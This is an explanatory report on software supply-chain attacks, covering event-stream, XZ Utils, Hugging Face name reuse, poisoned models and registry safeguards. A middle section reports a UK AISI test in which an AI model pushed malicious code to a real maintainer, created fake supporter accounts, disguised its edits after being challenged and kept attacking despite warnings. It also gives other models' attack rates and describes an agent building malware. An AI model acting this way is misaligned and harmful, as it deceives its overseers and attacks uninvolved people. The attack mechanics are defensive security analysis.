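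The purchases also create a new kind of dependence. Developers use uv to download packages, including at companies that compete with OpenAI. Those companies would have to trust OpenAI to keep the tool neutral and well maintained, or pay to replace it.

Theft is probably a greater danger than deliberate misuse, because a large AI company would have a lot to lose by attacking its own users. It can afford better security than a small company, but is also a more attractive target. Malicious packages ran inside OpenAI twice in the spring of 2026. If an intruder there gained permission to publish uv, a malicious release could reach developers who have never used an OpenAI product.

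## event-stream and XZ Utils: control given to a helpful stranger

In 2018 Dominic Tarr gave a popular npm package, event-stream, to a stranger who had offered to look after it, and the stranger used it to attack a Bitcoin wallet. Between 2021 and 2024 someone using the name Jia Tan did good work on XZ Utils, a compression program for Linux, became its co-maintainer, and then hid a backdoor in it. Both original maintainers were volunteers, and neither sold their project, whereas the owner of Essential Plugin did.

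### A package its author no longer used

event-stream helps JavaScript programs handle data piece by piece as it arrives. It was one of 422 npm packages that Tarr owned, according to Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018). Developers downloaded it more than 1.5 million times a week, but Tarr had not used it for years.

In September 2018 a user called right9ctrl offered to take over event-stream, and Tarr gave it to him. *Popular NPM Package Compromised* (2018), a collection of early reactions, quotes Tarr's explanation: "he emailed me and said he wanted to maintain the module".

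Tarr (2018), in *statement on event-stream compromise*, pointed out that npm developers had long shared publishing rights with contributors, and that he had done so before. He compared maintaining a popular package to being promoted from dishwasher to cook for an extra 50 cents an hour and far more responsibility, except that the maintainer gets no pay rise.

On September 9 the new maintainer released event-stream 3.3.6, which added a dependency called flatmap-stream. *A Systematic Analysis* dates the offer to early or mid-September, so at most a little over a week passed between the offer and the release. The first version of flatmap-stream, 0.1.0, was harmless, but event-stream's loose version rule also accepted 0.1.1, which contained the malware.

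npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* explains how the attack worked:

1. The malware was encrypted inside a file that looked like test data. The key was the description of whatever project was using the package, and only the description of Copay, a Bitcoin wallet, would unlock it. In any other project it did nothing.
2. When Copay's developers built a release, the unlocked code altered another of the wallet's dependencies, so the finished app contained the malware.
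3. On a customer's device, the malware checked for a balance above 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. If it found one, it sent the account details and private keys to the attacker.

Copay first said that no public release contained the code, then confirmed that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 did.

The attacker had used an outdated function, which caused a puzzling warning in another tool that relied on event-stream. On November 26, after someone reported the malware, npm removed it and took over the package. Tarr probably could not have published a fix himself, since developers of the Tuleap project noted that he seemed to have lost his publishing rights.

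CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability* says the malicious version was available for almost two months. That is shorter than the 11 weeks from September 9 to November 26, probably because the attacker published flatmap-stream 0.1.1 some weeks after the harmless version. Either way, PyPI's three-day waiting period would not have helped. CNCF estimates more than 12 million downloads, and Snyk estimates 8 million. CNCF's figure is roughly eight times the package's normal weekly downloads, so it includes people who had pinned an older version. Neither number is a good measure of the harm, since the malware was meant to rob only wealthy Copay users.

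### Pressure on the XZ maintainer

Lasse Collin designed the .xz file format with help from others between 2005 and 2008, and maintained XZ Utils in his spare time. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) follows the takeover through the project's public mailing list.

On October 29, 2021, Jia Tan sent the mailing list a small, harmless patch (a proposed code change). More followed, and they still look fine in hindsight. Collin had accepted four by April 22, 2022, when someone called Jigar Kumar complained that patches "spend years on this mailing list". In May, someone using the name Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologised for being slow, wrote that "my resources are too limited" and mentioned that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role.

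The messages then became harsher. "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer," Kumar wrote on June 7. Collin answered that his "ability to care has been fairly limited", mostly because of long-term mental health issues, and reminded the list that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". A week later Kumar replied, "Right now you choke your repo." On June 21 Ens sympathized with Collin about his health, said "the community desires more" and suggested that he hand over one of the two versions. By June 29 Collin was describing Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

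The journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of the e-mail addresses in this campaign appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. They were probably fakes, created to make Collin feel that he was failing his users at a time when Jia Tan was the only person offering to do the work.

By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly. Jia Tan published a first release in March 2023, almost 17 months after submitting a first patch, and two days later changed the settings of a Google service that tests open-source software so that its bug reports went to Jia Tan. In January 2024, Jia Tan also gained control of the project's website.

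### How the backdoor worked

On February 23, 2024, Jia Tan added the backdoor inside two test files. A compression project needs many odd or damaged files for testing, and many of XZ's had long been documented as handmade, so reviewers had little reason to look inside.

The next day Jia Tan published version 5.6.0. The release archive included a build script, missing from the public source code, that put the hidden code into XZ's finished library. Comparing the archive with the source would have revealed the script, but developers often add build scripts when they prepare a release, so the difference alone would not have seemed suspicious.

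The XZ backdoor targeted SSH, the usual way to log in to a remote Linux machine, including the cloud servers that AI developers rent. On Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora, the SSH server loads XZ's library through a component called libsystemd. The backdoor would have let the attacker run any command on such a machine without logging in.

### Discovery by accident

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor while looking into a delay of about 500 milliseconds in SSH logins. O'Reilly's *Attacking Supply Chains at the Source* notes that Freund said he was not a security researcher.

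| Date in 2024 | How far the backdoor had got |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Jia Tan publishes XZ 5.6.0 |
| February 26 | Debian adds it to "unstable", where new software arrives first |
| March 5 | Debian adds it to "testing", which becomes the next stable version |
| March 9 | Jia Tan publishes 5.6.1, with a new copy of the backdoor |
| March 27 | Debian updates to 5.6.1 |
| March 28 | Jia Tan asks Ubuntu to update; Freund warns Debian, which goes back to an older version |
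| March 29 | Freund warns the public; Red Hat announces that Fedora's development version and the Fedora 40 beta included the backdoor |

The backdoor had reached test versions of major Linux systems, but not the stable versions that most servers run. O'Reilly says it never did any damage. Fedora 40 was already in beta, so without Freund the finished version would probably have included the backdoor.

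The backdoor could have been caught earlier. On March 4, a memory-checking tool began to report errors at its entry point on Red Hat systems, but Jia Tan blamed something else and used version 5.6.1 to make the errors disappear. On February 29, another developer had proposed that libsystemd stop loading XZ's library, a change that would have defeated the attack. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, has speculated that this proposal led the attacker to hurry the release.

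On March 25, an unknown account named "Hans Jansen" asked Debian to adopt version 5.6.1, and other accounts with no history elsewhere supported the request. The Jansen account had contributed code in 2023 that the backdoor later relied on.

Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. The Record's *Researchers stop ‘credible takeover attempt’ similar to XZ Utils backdoor incident* reports that many people suspect a government because of the skill and effort involved.

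### The approach to OpenJS

Two weeks after Freund's warning, the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts JavaScript projects, disclosed what looked like a similar attempt. Ginn and Arasaratnam (2024), in *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering*, describe a series of similar e-mails sent under different names. The senders wanted OpenJS to update a popular project to "address any critical vulnerabilities", but named none. They also wanted to be made maintainers of the project, although they had done little for it.

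OpenJS gave none of them access. It noticed a similar pattern at two projects it did not host and alerted their leaders and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. OpenJS has not shown that the senders planned an attack, but there was no good reason to give them what they asked for.

Ginn and Arasaratnam listed warning signs for other maintainers:

- People whom the project barely knows pursue a maintainer in a friendly but persistent way.
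- A newcomer asks to become a maintainer, and other unknown accounts support the request.
- A proposed change contains files that humans cannot read, or code that is needlessly hard to understand.
- Security problems grow gradually, starting with a small change that tests whether anyone notices.
- Someone departs from the project's normal way of building and releasing software.
- Someone creates false urgency, especially to get past a review.

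They also advised maintainers to notice when a conversation leaves them feeling inadequate, which fits what happened to Collin.

The list fits XZ well partly because it was written with XZ in mind. It would have been less useful to Tarr, who apparently received one ordinary request from a stranger. Impatient users with a real problem can also show several of these warning signs, and a maintainer who treated them all as attackers would soon have nobody left to help with the project.

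### What vetting could have shown

Vetting new maintainers might have protected event-stream. If Tarr had asked right9ctrl for a few months of ordinary contributions before giving them control, the attacker might have moved on to an easier package.

But XZ's attacker passed a much longer test than that. Jia Tan did more than a year of useful work before publishing a release, and the backdoor came 11 months later. A record of good patches shows that someone is competent and patient, but not what they intend to do later.

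Checking identities could have shown a little more. A search for Kumar's and Ens's e-mail addresses might have made Collin suspicious of the pressure, if not of Jia Tan. Ginn and Arasaratnam suggest asking whether anyone has seen a contributor in meetings or at events. That would stop some impostors, but the Axios attackers staged a video meeting with fake participants. A government could also send a real person with real identity papers, and an unpaid maintainer has no practical way to investigate that person.

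A strict real-name rule would also exclude honest people. Chris Hughes of the security company Endor Labs told The Record that unknown people using aliases often maintain important projects. Developers may have good reasons to use an alias, such as working on privacy tools under a hostile government, having a stalker, or not wanting strangers to contact their employer. Losing them would leave fewer people to share the work, and a determined attacker could still use someone else's name or invent one.

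Refusing help is also risky. Hughes estimates that a quarter of the projects have a single maintainer and that 94% have fewer than ten. If Collin had turned everyone away, XZ would still have depended on one exhausted person, whose account somebody could have hijacked, and bugs would have taken longer to fix.

It therefore seems better to accept help but limit what any one person can do. Tarr could have let right9ctrl propose changes while keeping the right to publish, although he would then have had to read them. He could also have announced that nobody was maintaining event-stream, so that its users could replace it or help maintain it. Tarr himself preferred that people who depend on a package help maintain it. He also suggested paying maintainers.

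Ginn and Arasaratnam recommend that a second developer review every change, even one from a maintainer. This is sensible, but XZ had only two maintainers, and one was the attacker. Review is also a weak check when the reviewer is tired and trusts the author. The project's records list Collin as the person who added a change by Jia Tan in which a small typo disabled a security feature. Collin may have missed the typo, unless somebody forged the record.

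Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the security company Chainguard, proposed a "retirement home" for software, where a trusted group would take over projects that their maintainers no longer want. It would have suited event-stream, since Tarr wanted to give up the package. Arasaratnam worried that an attacker might join the group and gain control of many projects at once. The group would need to vet its members, but unlike a lone volunteer, it could do this properly and require several people to approve each release.

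### An AI model creates fake supporters

In July 2026 an AI model used a cruder version of the XZ method on a real maintainer without being told to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing whether models could break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

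According to AISI's incident report of August 2026, models acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The report lists 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

In the most severe case, according to AISI's October summary (AISI, 2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model told the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair."

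The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). AISI accepted that its test design had partly enabled the behaviour. Some runs also had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible to complete by permitted means, but the model also misbehaved in some runs without that fault.

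Mythos 5 often described the people it targeted as simulated characters in the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this mistake explained the attack. The researchers replayed the incident without internet access and added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With this information, the model usually replied, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. It still continued the attack in every replay with all 16 additions, so the mistake alone does not explain the attack. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in 3 of 25 replays.

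One of the model's arguments should worry maintainers in particular. The project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant. Mythos 5 often took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent and part of the exercise, even though many human developers keep such files.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The figure was 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, and zero for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5.

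The low figures for newer Claude models are encouraging but hard to interpret, because those models more often recognised that they were being tested. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain. In 89% of its runs, it wrote in its reasoning that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet.

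When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back, the main reason recorded in their reasoning was usually a practical obstacle. In one run, Mythos 5 could not get a working e-mail address or pass the human-verification check when trying to open a GitHub account. Such checks evidently stop some attempts, but they will protect maintainers less as models get better at passing them.

### What AI changes for tired maintainers

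The July incident lasted four days, and a careful maintainer detected it. A patient attack like the one on XZ would be harder to spot, and AI could make it much less work. Jia Tan built a good record through more than two years of skilled work on one project. A capable model could write useful patches for hundreds of projects at once and pose as impatient users of each. This is an inference from what models can now do, and the AISI incident is not an example of it. If it is right, a long record of helpful contributions will become weaker evidence that a newcomer is trustworthy.

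AI also adds to the work that wears maintainers out. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, announced that the project would stop paying for reports of security flaws because too many poor reports, often written with AI, were taking up its small team's time. Anyone can now produce a convincing report or patch in minutes, but a maintainer may need hours to find out that it is wrong. Good reports also create work, because somebody has to write, test and release the fix.

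Collin was struggling to keep up in 2022, when people still wrote most patches by hand. If AI-written patches lengthen a maintainer's queue, the maintainer has more reason to welcome a volunteer's help and less time to check who the volunteer is. AI tools can do some of the checking, as WordPress.org's automatic review does for plugins, but a small project needs someone to set them up and deal with their mistakes.

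## Hugging Face: trained models whose names can pass to a new owner

On Hugging Face, the largest model hub, an attacker may be able to take over a model's name without deceiving its maintainer. If a maintainer deletes their account, someone else can register the account's name and upload a different model under it, much as the buyer of an expired e-mail domain can take over a package account. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, September 2025) showed that a model replaced in this way could run the researchers' code on Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Both researchers work for Unit 42, which later analysed the August 2026 worm.

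### How a program asks for a model

A model's full name on Hugging Face has two parts. The first part is the name of a user or an organisation, according to Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*. If an organisation called AIOrg publishes a model called Translator_v1, the model's full name is `AIOrg/Translator_v1`. Two accounts can't have the same name at the same time.

Many developers load models with the Python library Transformers by writing `from_pretrained("AIOrg/Translator_v1")`. The library downloads the files stored under that name, which include the weights (the numbers set during training), settings and sometimes Python code. It downloads the newest version unless the developer specifies one.

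A developer's program requests a model by its account name, and the request does not identify who owned the account when the developer chose the model. If an account name such as AIOrg now belongs to someone else, the same request returns the new owner's files.

### A deleted account and a transferred model

Saraf and Balassiano use an invented company, DentalAI, to explain the problem. Its model, `DentalAI/toothfAIry`, finds cavities in dental images, and diagnostic tools and open-source projects load it by name.

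Suppose DentalAI deletes its Hugging Face account. Programs that request its model, toothfAIry, receive a "not found" error. An attacker then registers the name DentalAI and uploads a malicious model, also called toothfAIry. The programs start working again, but they now load the attacker's model. The errors should alert developers, although a busy developer might not investigate once they stop.

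Suppose a company called Dentalligence buys DentalAI and transfers the toothfAIry model to its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so existing programs keep working. The staff then delete the old DentalAI account, which looks like routine cleanup. The redirect still works until an attacker registers DentalAI and uploads a different model named toothfAIry. Hugging Face then sends the attacker's model to everyone who uses the old name.

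SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* notes that a takeover after a transfer may attract less suspicion because the model stays available throughout. The buyer could prevent such a takeover by keeping the old account, even if it is empty.

Under Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, an administrator of one organisation can move a model to another organisation if they also have permission to write there. It is less clear what happens when an organisation changes its name. In *How to change your username*, a 2026 discussion on Hugging Face's forum, a user looked for a public promise that all of a renamed organisation's old model names would keep working, and found none.

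### The demonstrations on Google's and Microsoft's clouds

Google's Vertex AI is a service for building and running models. Its catalogue, Model Garden, lets customers deploy many Hugging Face models in a few steps. A green tick marks the models that Google has verified will run there. Saraf and Balassiano found several verified models whose authors no longer had Hugging Face accounts.

The researchers registered one of the missing authors' names and uploaded a model under the original model's name. It contained a reverse shell, a program that connects to an attacker's computer and runs commands from it. When Vertex AI deployed the model, the researchers gained control of its container, the isolated environment in which it ran. They described this container as having limited scope within Google's cloud.

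The same method worked on Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent service. The researchers obtained the permissions of the endpoint, the running service that answers requests to the model. They called this an initial access point into the customer's Azure environment. How much further an intruder could go presumably depends on the permissions the customer gave the endpoint.

In both cases the customer trusted a large company's catalogue, and the company relied on the model's name to identify it. Google's tick showed that a model could run on Vertex AI, but Google wasn't checking whether the original author still controlled it.

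The researchers removed their malicious code after the tests and did not report any criminal use of the method. They had told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist, marks them "verification unsuccessful" and blocks their deployment. This helps, but an attacker who registers a name within hours of its deletion could avoid detection, because the next scan would find an account with that name.

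Microsoft and Hugging Face also received reports. Saraf and Balassiano described no fix by either company and wrote that the risk still existed. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* likewise mentions a change only at Google.

Kaggle, a data science site that Google owns, also offered several models with the same weakness. The researchers found thousands of open-source projects on GitHub that referred to models whose names anyone could claim. Some of the references were in default settings or example notebooks, where a developer might not think of them as dependencies.

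### Whether anyone can still claim a deleted name

On Hugging Face, a trained model's name can probably pass to a new owner. The best recent evidence is a June 2026 study by Gu, Pu and colleagues of apps hosted on Hugging Face and two other hubs. *Your Space is My Zone* reports that Hugging Face allows people to reuse the names of deleted accounts. Gu and colleagues recommend restricting the reuse of important names, as GitHub does. Hugging Face has fixed several of the problems they reported, but the paper does not list name reuse among the fixes. Unless Hugging Face announces a change, developers should assume that someone else can take the name of a deleted account.

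GitHub's rules also allow account names to pass to new owners. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025), a study of add-ons that connect AI models to other software, notes that GitHub releases the name of a deleted account after 90 days. Of 1,379 broken links to such add-ons, 212 led to account names that anyone could register.

Gu and colleagues also found that an attacker could exploit an organisation's name before the organisation registered it. The attacker guesses the name, registers it, creates a private app and obtains an access token that lasts 24 hours. The attacker then deletes the app and the account. If the organisation registers the name and creates an app with the same name as the deleted one before the token expires, the token opens the new app. Looking at GitHub makes guessing easier, because 4,329 of the 8,462 organisations with apps on Hugging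 Face had the same name as an organisation on GitHub.

Web addresses cause a similar problem. Hugging Face joins the account name and the app name with a hyphen to make an app's address, so `user/space-name` and `user-space/name` get the same address. If the owner of the first app deletes it, someone else can create the second, which will then appear on any website that still embeds the original. Gu and colleagues found 152 websites that embedded such apps, and nine were vulnerable to this attack.

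Hugging Face's staff can reassign a name when someone complains. In May 2025, Kastner asked other developers of the Linux system Debian whether the project controlled the account named after it (*Anyone know who as claimed the Debian organization on HF?*, 2025). Hugging Face later transferred the name to the project. Reassignment helps a well-known project that notices the problem, but it can't protect people who use a model whose author has left and isn't watching.

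Criminals may not wait for a deletion, since they can upload a convincing fake under a new name. In October 2026, Antipov reported large numbers of fake models on Hugging Face in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*. One of the most popular contained no neural network. But someone who uploads a fake has to attract new users, unlike someone who claims a name that programs already request.

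### What a replaced model can do

Someone who replaces a model can do harm through its code, settings or weights. Two common defences are safetensors, a file format that stores weights without executable code, and scanners that search model files for signs of malware. Both are most useful against malicious code.

| What the attacker changes | Does safetensors help? | Do file scanners help? |
|---|---|---|
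| Files that run code when a program loads them | Yes for the weights, but not for Python files stored beside them | Often, but an attacker can evade them |
| Settings or prompt templates | No | Sometimes, if the change looks suspicious |
| Weights, to change the model's behaviour | No | Very little |

#### Code that runs on loading

Many models are saved in pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Those instructions can run commands, so just loading a malicious pickle file can infect a computer. The safetensors format avoids this because it stores only numbers and a description of how to arrange them.

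However, an attacker who takes over a model's name can switch formats, so a developer who has always received safetensors files might receive a pickle file instead, unless their program accepts only safetensors. In Transformers, the developer can require this with `use_safetensors=True`.

Safetensors also doesn't protect against malicious Python code elsewhere in the download. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes how an AI agent published a fake version of a Llama model on November 24. The model's settings file pointed to malicious Python files. If someone loaded the model with `trust_remote_code=True`, a setting that permits a model's own code to run, those files would run on their computer before the program read any weights.

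The agent tested the model on its own machine and published its own keys by mistake. Five hours later it uploaded a second malicious model, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it even though it contained no weights. By the end of the day Hugging Face had disabled all 13 repositories involved. JFrog, the security company that discovered them, found no sign of a real victim.

Hugging Face uses several scanners, including one from JFrog. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, July 2026) tested new ways of hiding malicious code in pickle files against ten scanners and four model hubs. The most effective method had an evasion rate of 63% across the scanners. It also defeated a safeguard in PyTorch, the software that many of these models run on. The safeguard is a restricted loading mode that is on by default and should refuse dangerous instructions.

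The 63% miss rate applies to an attack built to evade scanners, not to malware on the hub in general. But someone who has claimed a popular model's name might well build such an attack, so a clean scan is weak evidence that a new owner's pickle file is safe.

#### Settings and prompt templates

A chat template arranges the developer's instructions and the user's question into the text that a model reads. An attacker who edits the template could add hidden instructions to every conversation without changing the weights.

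*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a November 26 scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models, with poisoned chat templates and a Windows trojan. People had downloaded these models 2,428 times. All five used GGUF, a format popular with people who run models on their own computers. In two of them, the attacker had placed the trojan after the end of the model's data, which the software that loads the model does not read.

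Hugging Face disabled the five repositories, but a copy of one model was still available on Ollama, another service for distributing models. Five out of more than three million is encouraging, though the scan counted only the cases it could detect.

Developers also copy wrappers, the scripts that prepare a question for a model and tidy up its answer. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) tested malicious wrappers with fifteen models in August. They put a hidden marker in a wrapper and matching values in its settings file. When both were present, the wrapper changed the model's answer, for example by adding text at the start. The weights, the training data and the user's question stayed the same.

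A person who inspected only the wrapper or only the settings file could easily miss the connection, and a check of the weights would find nothing wrong. An important limitation is that the demonstration needs a secret key that is in neither file, so a real attacker would also have to get that key onto the victim's system. Simpler versions that used only one of the files also worked but were easier to detect.

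#### Altered weights

The new owner of toothfAIry could also retrain it to overlook certain cavities. The altered model would contain no malicious code, and its weights could be stored in safetensors as reliably as the originals. A scanner that looks for dangerous commands would not flag it, and a person could not predict the model's behaviour by reading the weights.

A developer who had recorded the original file's hash could tell that the weights had changed, but not whether the change was harmful. Testing the model on images with known answers might reveal a general loss of accuracy, but would be much less likely to reveal a backdoor that changes the diagnosis only when an image contains a particular mark.

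There is little evidence about how often attackers plant backdoors in models on public hubs. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, October 2026) checked the warnings attached to 289 models that appeared in developers' code and found none for a backdoor. Such backdoors may be rare, or the scanners may be bad at finding them.

### How flagged models spread through reuse

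In that study, Nguyen and colleagues mainly wanted to find out what happens after a scanner flags a model. They took 16,977 Hugging Face models from Insights DB, a security-warning database run by the company Protect AI. They searched GitHub for the models' exact names and used Hugging Face's records to find apps and newer models based on them.

| Where the flagged models appeared | Flagged models | Extent of reuse |
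|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that publish packages | 68 | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Models adapted from them | 136 | 419 new models |
| Apps on Hugging Face | 657 | 1,239 apps |

One example is `lxyuan/distilbert-student`, a sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads. Nguyen and colleagues found it in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 Hugging Face apps. Other people had adapted it into 24 models, only four of which had moved to safetensors. A warning on the original model's page may not reach people who use those adaptations.

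A flag does not prove that a model is malicious. The flagged model mentioned most often on GitHub was one Hugging Face had made for testing software, and the list also included an official Ultralytics model. The totals therefore measure how widely developers reuse models that carry warnings, and are weak evidence of how many computers attackers have infected.

The researchers then examined 1,156 non-test Python files from 817 repositories. They converted each file into a graph showing how the model's name passed through the program, and used an algorithm to find patterns that recurred across projects. Removing duplicates left 195 patterns, none of which included a step to verify where the model came from or whether anyone had altered it. Some programs had conditions around the loading step, but these decided things such as which model to use or whether a copy was already on the machine.

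This method finds common habits, so it could have missed careful checks that only a few projects make. It also removed most text values from the graphs. Developers who fix a model to one revision write that revision as a text value, so the study probably can't show how many did this.

For the most common frameworks, the researchers also compared the way a program loaded a model with the specific warning about that model. They identified 554 relevant cases, and in 553 the program loaded the model in a way that matched the danger in the warning. Most involved pickle or similar formats:

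- In 272 cases, the program used a loading function that had no protection against malicious files.
- In 261 cases, protection was available but the developer had left it out or switched it off.

The second figure may overstate the current risk because it includes programs that call PyTorch's loading function without specifying the restricted mode, which recent versions of PyTorch use by default. But in 48 cases the developer had explicitly allowed a model's own code to run, and newer software would not necessarily prevent that.

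The study found that thousands of projects refer to models by name, and that their code seldom seems to check what it downloads. If an attacker gained control of one of those names, many of the projects using it would probably load the replacement, though the study was not about names changing hands.

### Fixing a model to one revision

Developers can protect themselves by pinning a model, as they would a package. Hugging Face stores each model in a Git repository, which keeps a history of changes. Every saved version, or commit, has an identifier calculated from its contents and history. A developer can include the identifier in the request:

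`from_pretrained("DentalAI/toothfAIry", revision="abcdef1234567890")`

The program will then accept only that commit. If an attacker registers DentalAI and creates a new toothfAIry, it won't contain the old commit, so the request will fail. The attacker could upload a copy of the original repository with its full history, but the program would receive the original, harmless version.

This works only if the developer uses a commit identifier. A revision can also be a branch name, such as `main`, or a version label, and the repository's owner can move either to different files. The attackers who hijacked the Trivy scanner exploited the same weakness in the labels on its add-ons.

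Pinning would have stopped the dental attack in both of its forms, and it costs almost nothing. Hugging Face recommends it but does not require it. It still leaves several problems:

- **The original may disappear.** If DentalAI deletes its account, a pinned program cannot download the model again. Saraf and Balassiano recommend that developers of important systems check the model and keep their own copy.
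- **One program may need several pins.** Developers often load a model and its tokenizer, which divides text into the pieces that the model reads, with separate requests. Some also add an adapter, a small set of extra weights from another author. A settings file can even refer to code in a different repository. An attacker needs only one unpinned part.
- **The chosen version may already be bad.** Pinning keeps a harmful template or a backdoor in place as reliably as it keeps a good model. A developer still needs some reason to trust the first version, such as a company's list of approved models.
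- **Somebody else may make the request.** A customer who chooses a model from a cloud catalogue usually depends on the catalogue's operator to fetch the right files.

Pinning also relies on Hugging Face to send the files that belong to the commit. Nguyen and colleagues say there is no established way to tie a model's name to a verified hash, as pip can for a package. This matters if someone breaks into the hub itself. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that AI agents did so earlier in 2026. A developer who keeps a checked copy of a model would not have to download it from the hub again.

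## What package registries check before a release goes out

PyPI and npm mainly check whether an upload comes from an account or build pipeline that is allowed to publish. They check the contents of the upload much less. Until a few years ago, publishing often required only a password, which an attacker could sometimes reset by e-mail.

### The ctx hijack and expired e-mail domains

In May 2022 an attacker took over ctx, a small Python utility on PyPI that its author had not updated for years. The author's account used an e-mail address at a private web domain whose registration had lapsed. The attacker registered the domain, requested a password reset from PyPI and received the link. According to the security company ReversingLabs, the attacker replaced the utility with a version that stole credentials, API keys and other environment variables. The malicious versions stayed on PyPI for about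 ten days, so a three-day waiting period would have protected only some users.

The following year, researchers at the company Illustria found that an npm package installed roughly four million times a week was open to the same attack.

PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025) describes the defence PyPI has since added. An expired domain normally goes through a 30-day redemption period, in which the old owner can still buy it back for a high fee, and then waits five days for deletion. PyPI therefore checks domains every 30 days, so it should check an expired domain at least once before a stranger can register it. If a domain is in redemption, PyPI stops treating email addresses there as verified and will not send password resets to them. By August 2025 it had removed verified status from more than 1,800 addresses.

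PyPI does not detect when a domain changes hands without expiring, because it assumes that both parties agreed to the transfer. But a stolen mailbox is less useful to an attacker than it was in 2022, because every account active since January 1, 2024 has two-factor authentication. The attacker would also need the second factor or have to get through PyPI's account recovery process. The accounts most at risk are those that have been inactive since before 2024, and an abandoned package like ctx is quite likely to belong to one.

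### Login rules and stored tokens

In November 2022, GitHub, which runs npm, began requiring two-factor login for maintainers of the most important packages, defined as those with more than a million weekly downloads or more than 500 dependents (GitHub, *High-impact package maintainers now require 2FA*, 2022).

Some second factors are weaker than others. A fake login page can trick someone into typing a six-digit code, but a hardware key responds only to the genuine site. In its review of the year, PyPI (2025) reported that more than 52% of active users had the stronger kind of second factor. Users who log in with typed codes must also confirm the login by e-mail.

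Attackers have also got around npm's login by taking over an account, replacing its e-mail address and creating a new token to publish with. Since June 2026, npm has blocked high-impact accounts from publishing for 72 hours after an e-mail change or the use of a recovery code, according to GitHub's *npm adds preventive account protection for high-impact accounts* (2026). It also sends an alert to the old address. The Axios attackers changed their victim's e-mail address, so this rule might have stopped them, but only if they made the change before publishing. In September, npm extended the hold for recovery-code use to all accounts, according to GitHub's *npm extends recovery-code security holds to all accounts* (2026). That announcement does not mention e-mail changes, which apparently still trigger a hold only for high-impact accounts.

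None of this helps against a stolen publishing token, which works without a login. In one 2025 campaign, attackers altered projects' GitHub workflows to send stored PyPI tokens to outside servers. PyPI cancelled the affected tokens and found no sign that the attackers had used them.

npm is now phasing such tokens out. It cancelled the oldest kind on December 9, 2025. The replacements can write to packages for at most 90 days, as GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025) explains. That is longer than the seven days proposed in GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025), and a thief needs only minutes.

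Automated pipelines cannot type in a two-factor code, so npm lets developers create tokens that bypass the second factor. Until GitHub restricted these tokens on July 31, 2026, someone who stole one could use it to add a new maintainer or create more tokens (*Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens*, 2026). In January 2027, GitHub intends to stop these tokens from publishing directly. They will only be able to stage a release, which means uploading it and leaving it hidden until a maintainer approves it with a second factor.

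Developers can already choose a token with this limit, but GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) warns that the token can still do other things, such as move a version label. A thief could presumably use it to point `latest` at an old release with a known security flaw.

PyPI still accepts stored tokens, but in July 2026 it limited what a thief can do with one by rejecting new files for any release more than 14 days old (*Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). A Python release often consists of several files for different operating systems, and maintainers could previously add files years later. An attacker could have added a malicious file to a trusted old release, and a project that had pinned the version but not the file's hash might have installed it. PyPI knew of no such attack and thought this was only because attackers had not realised it was possible.

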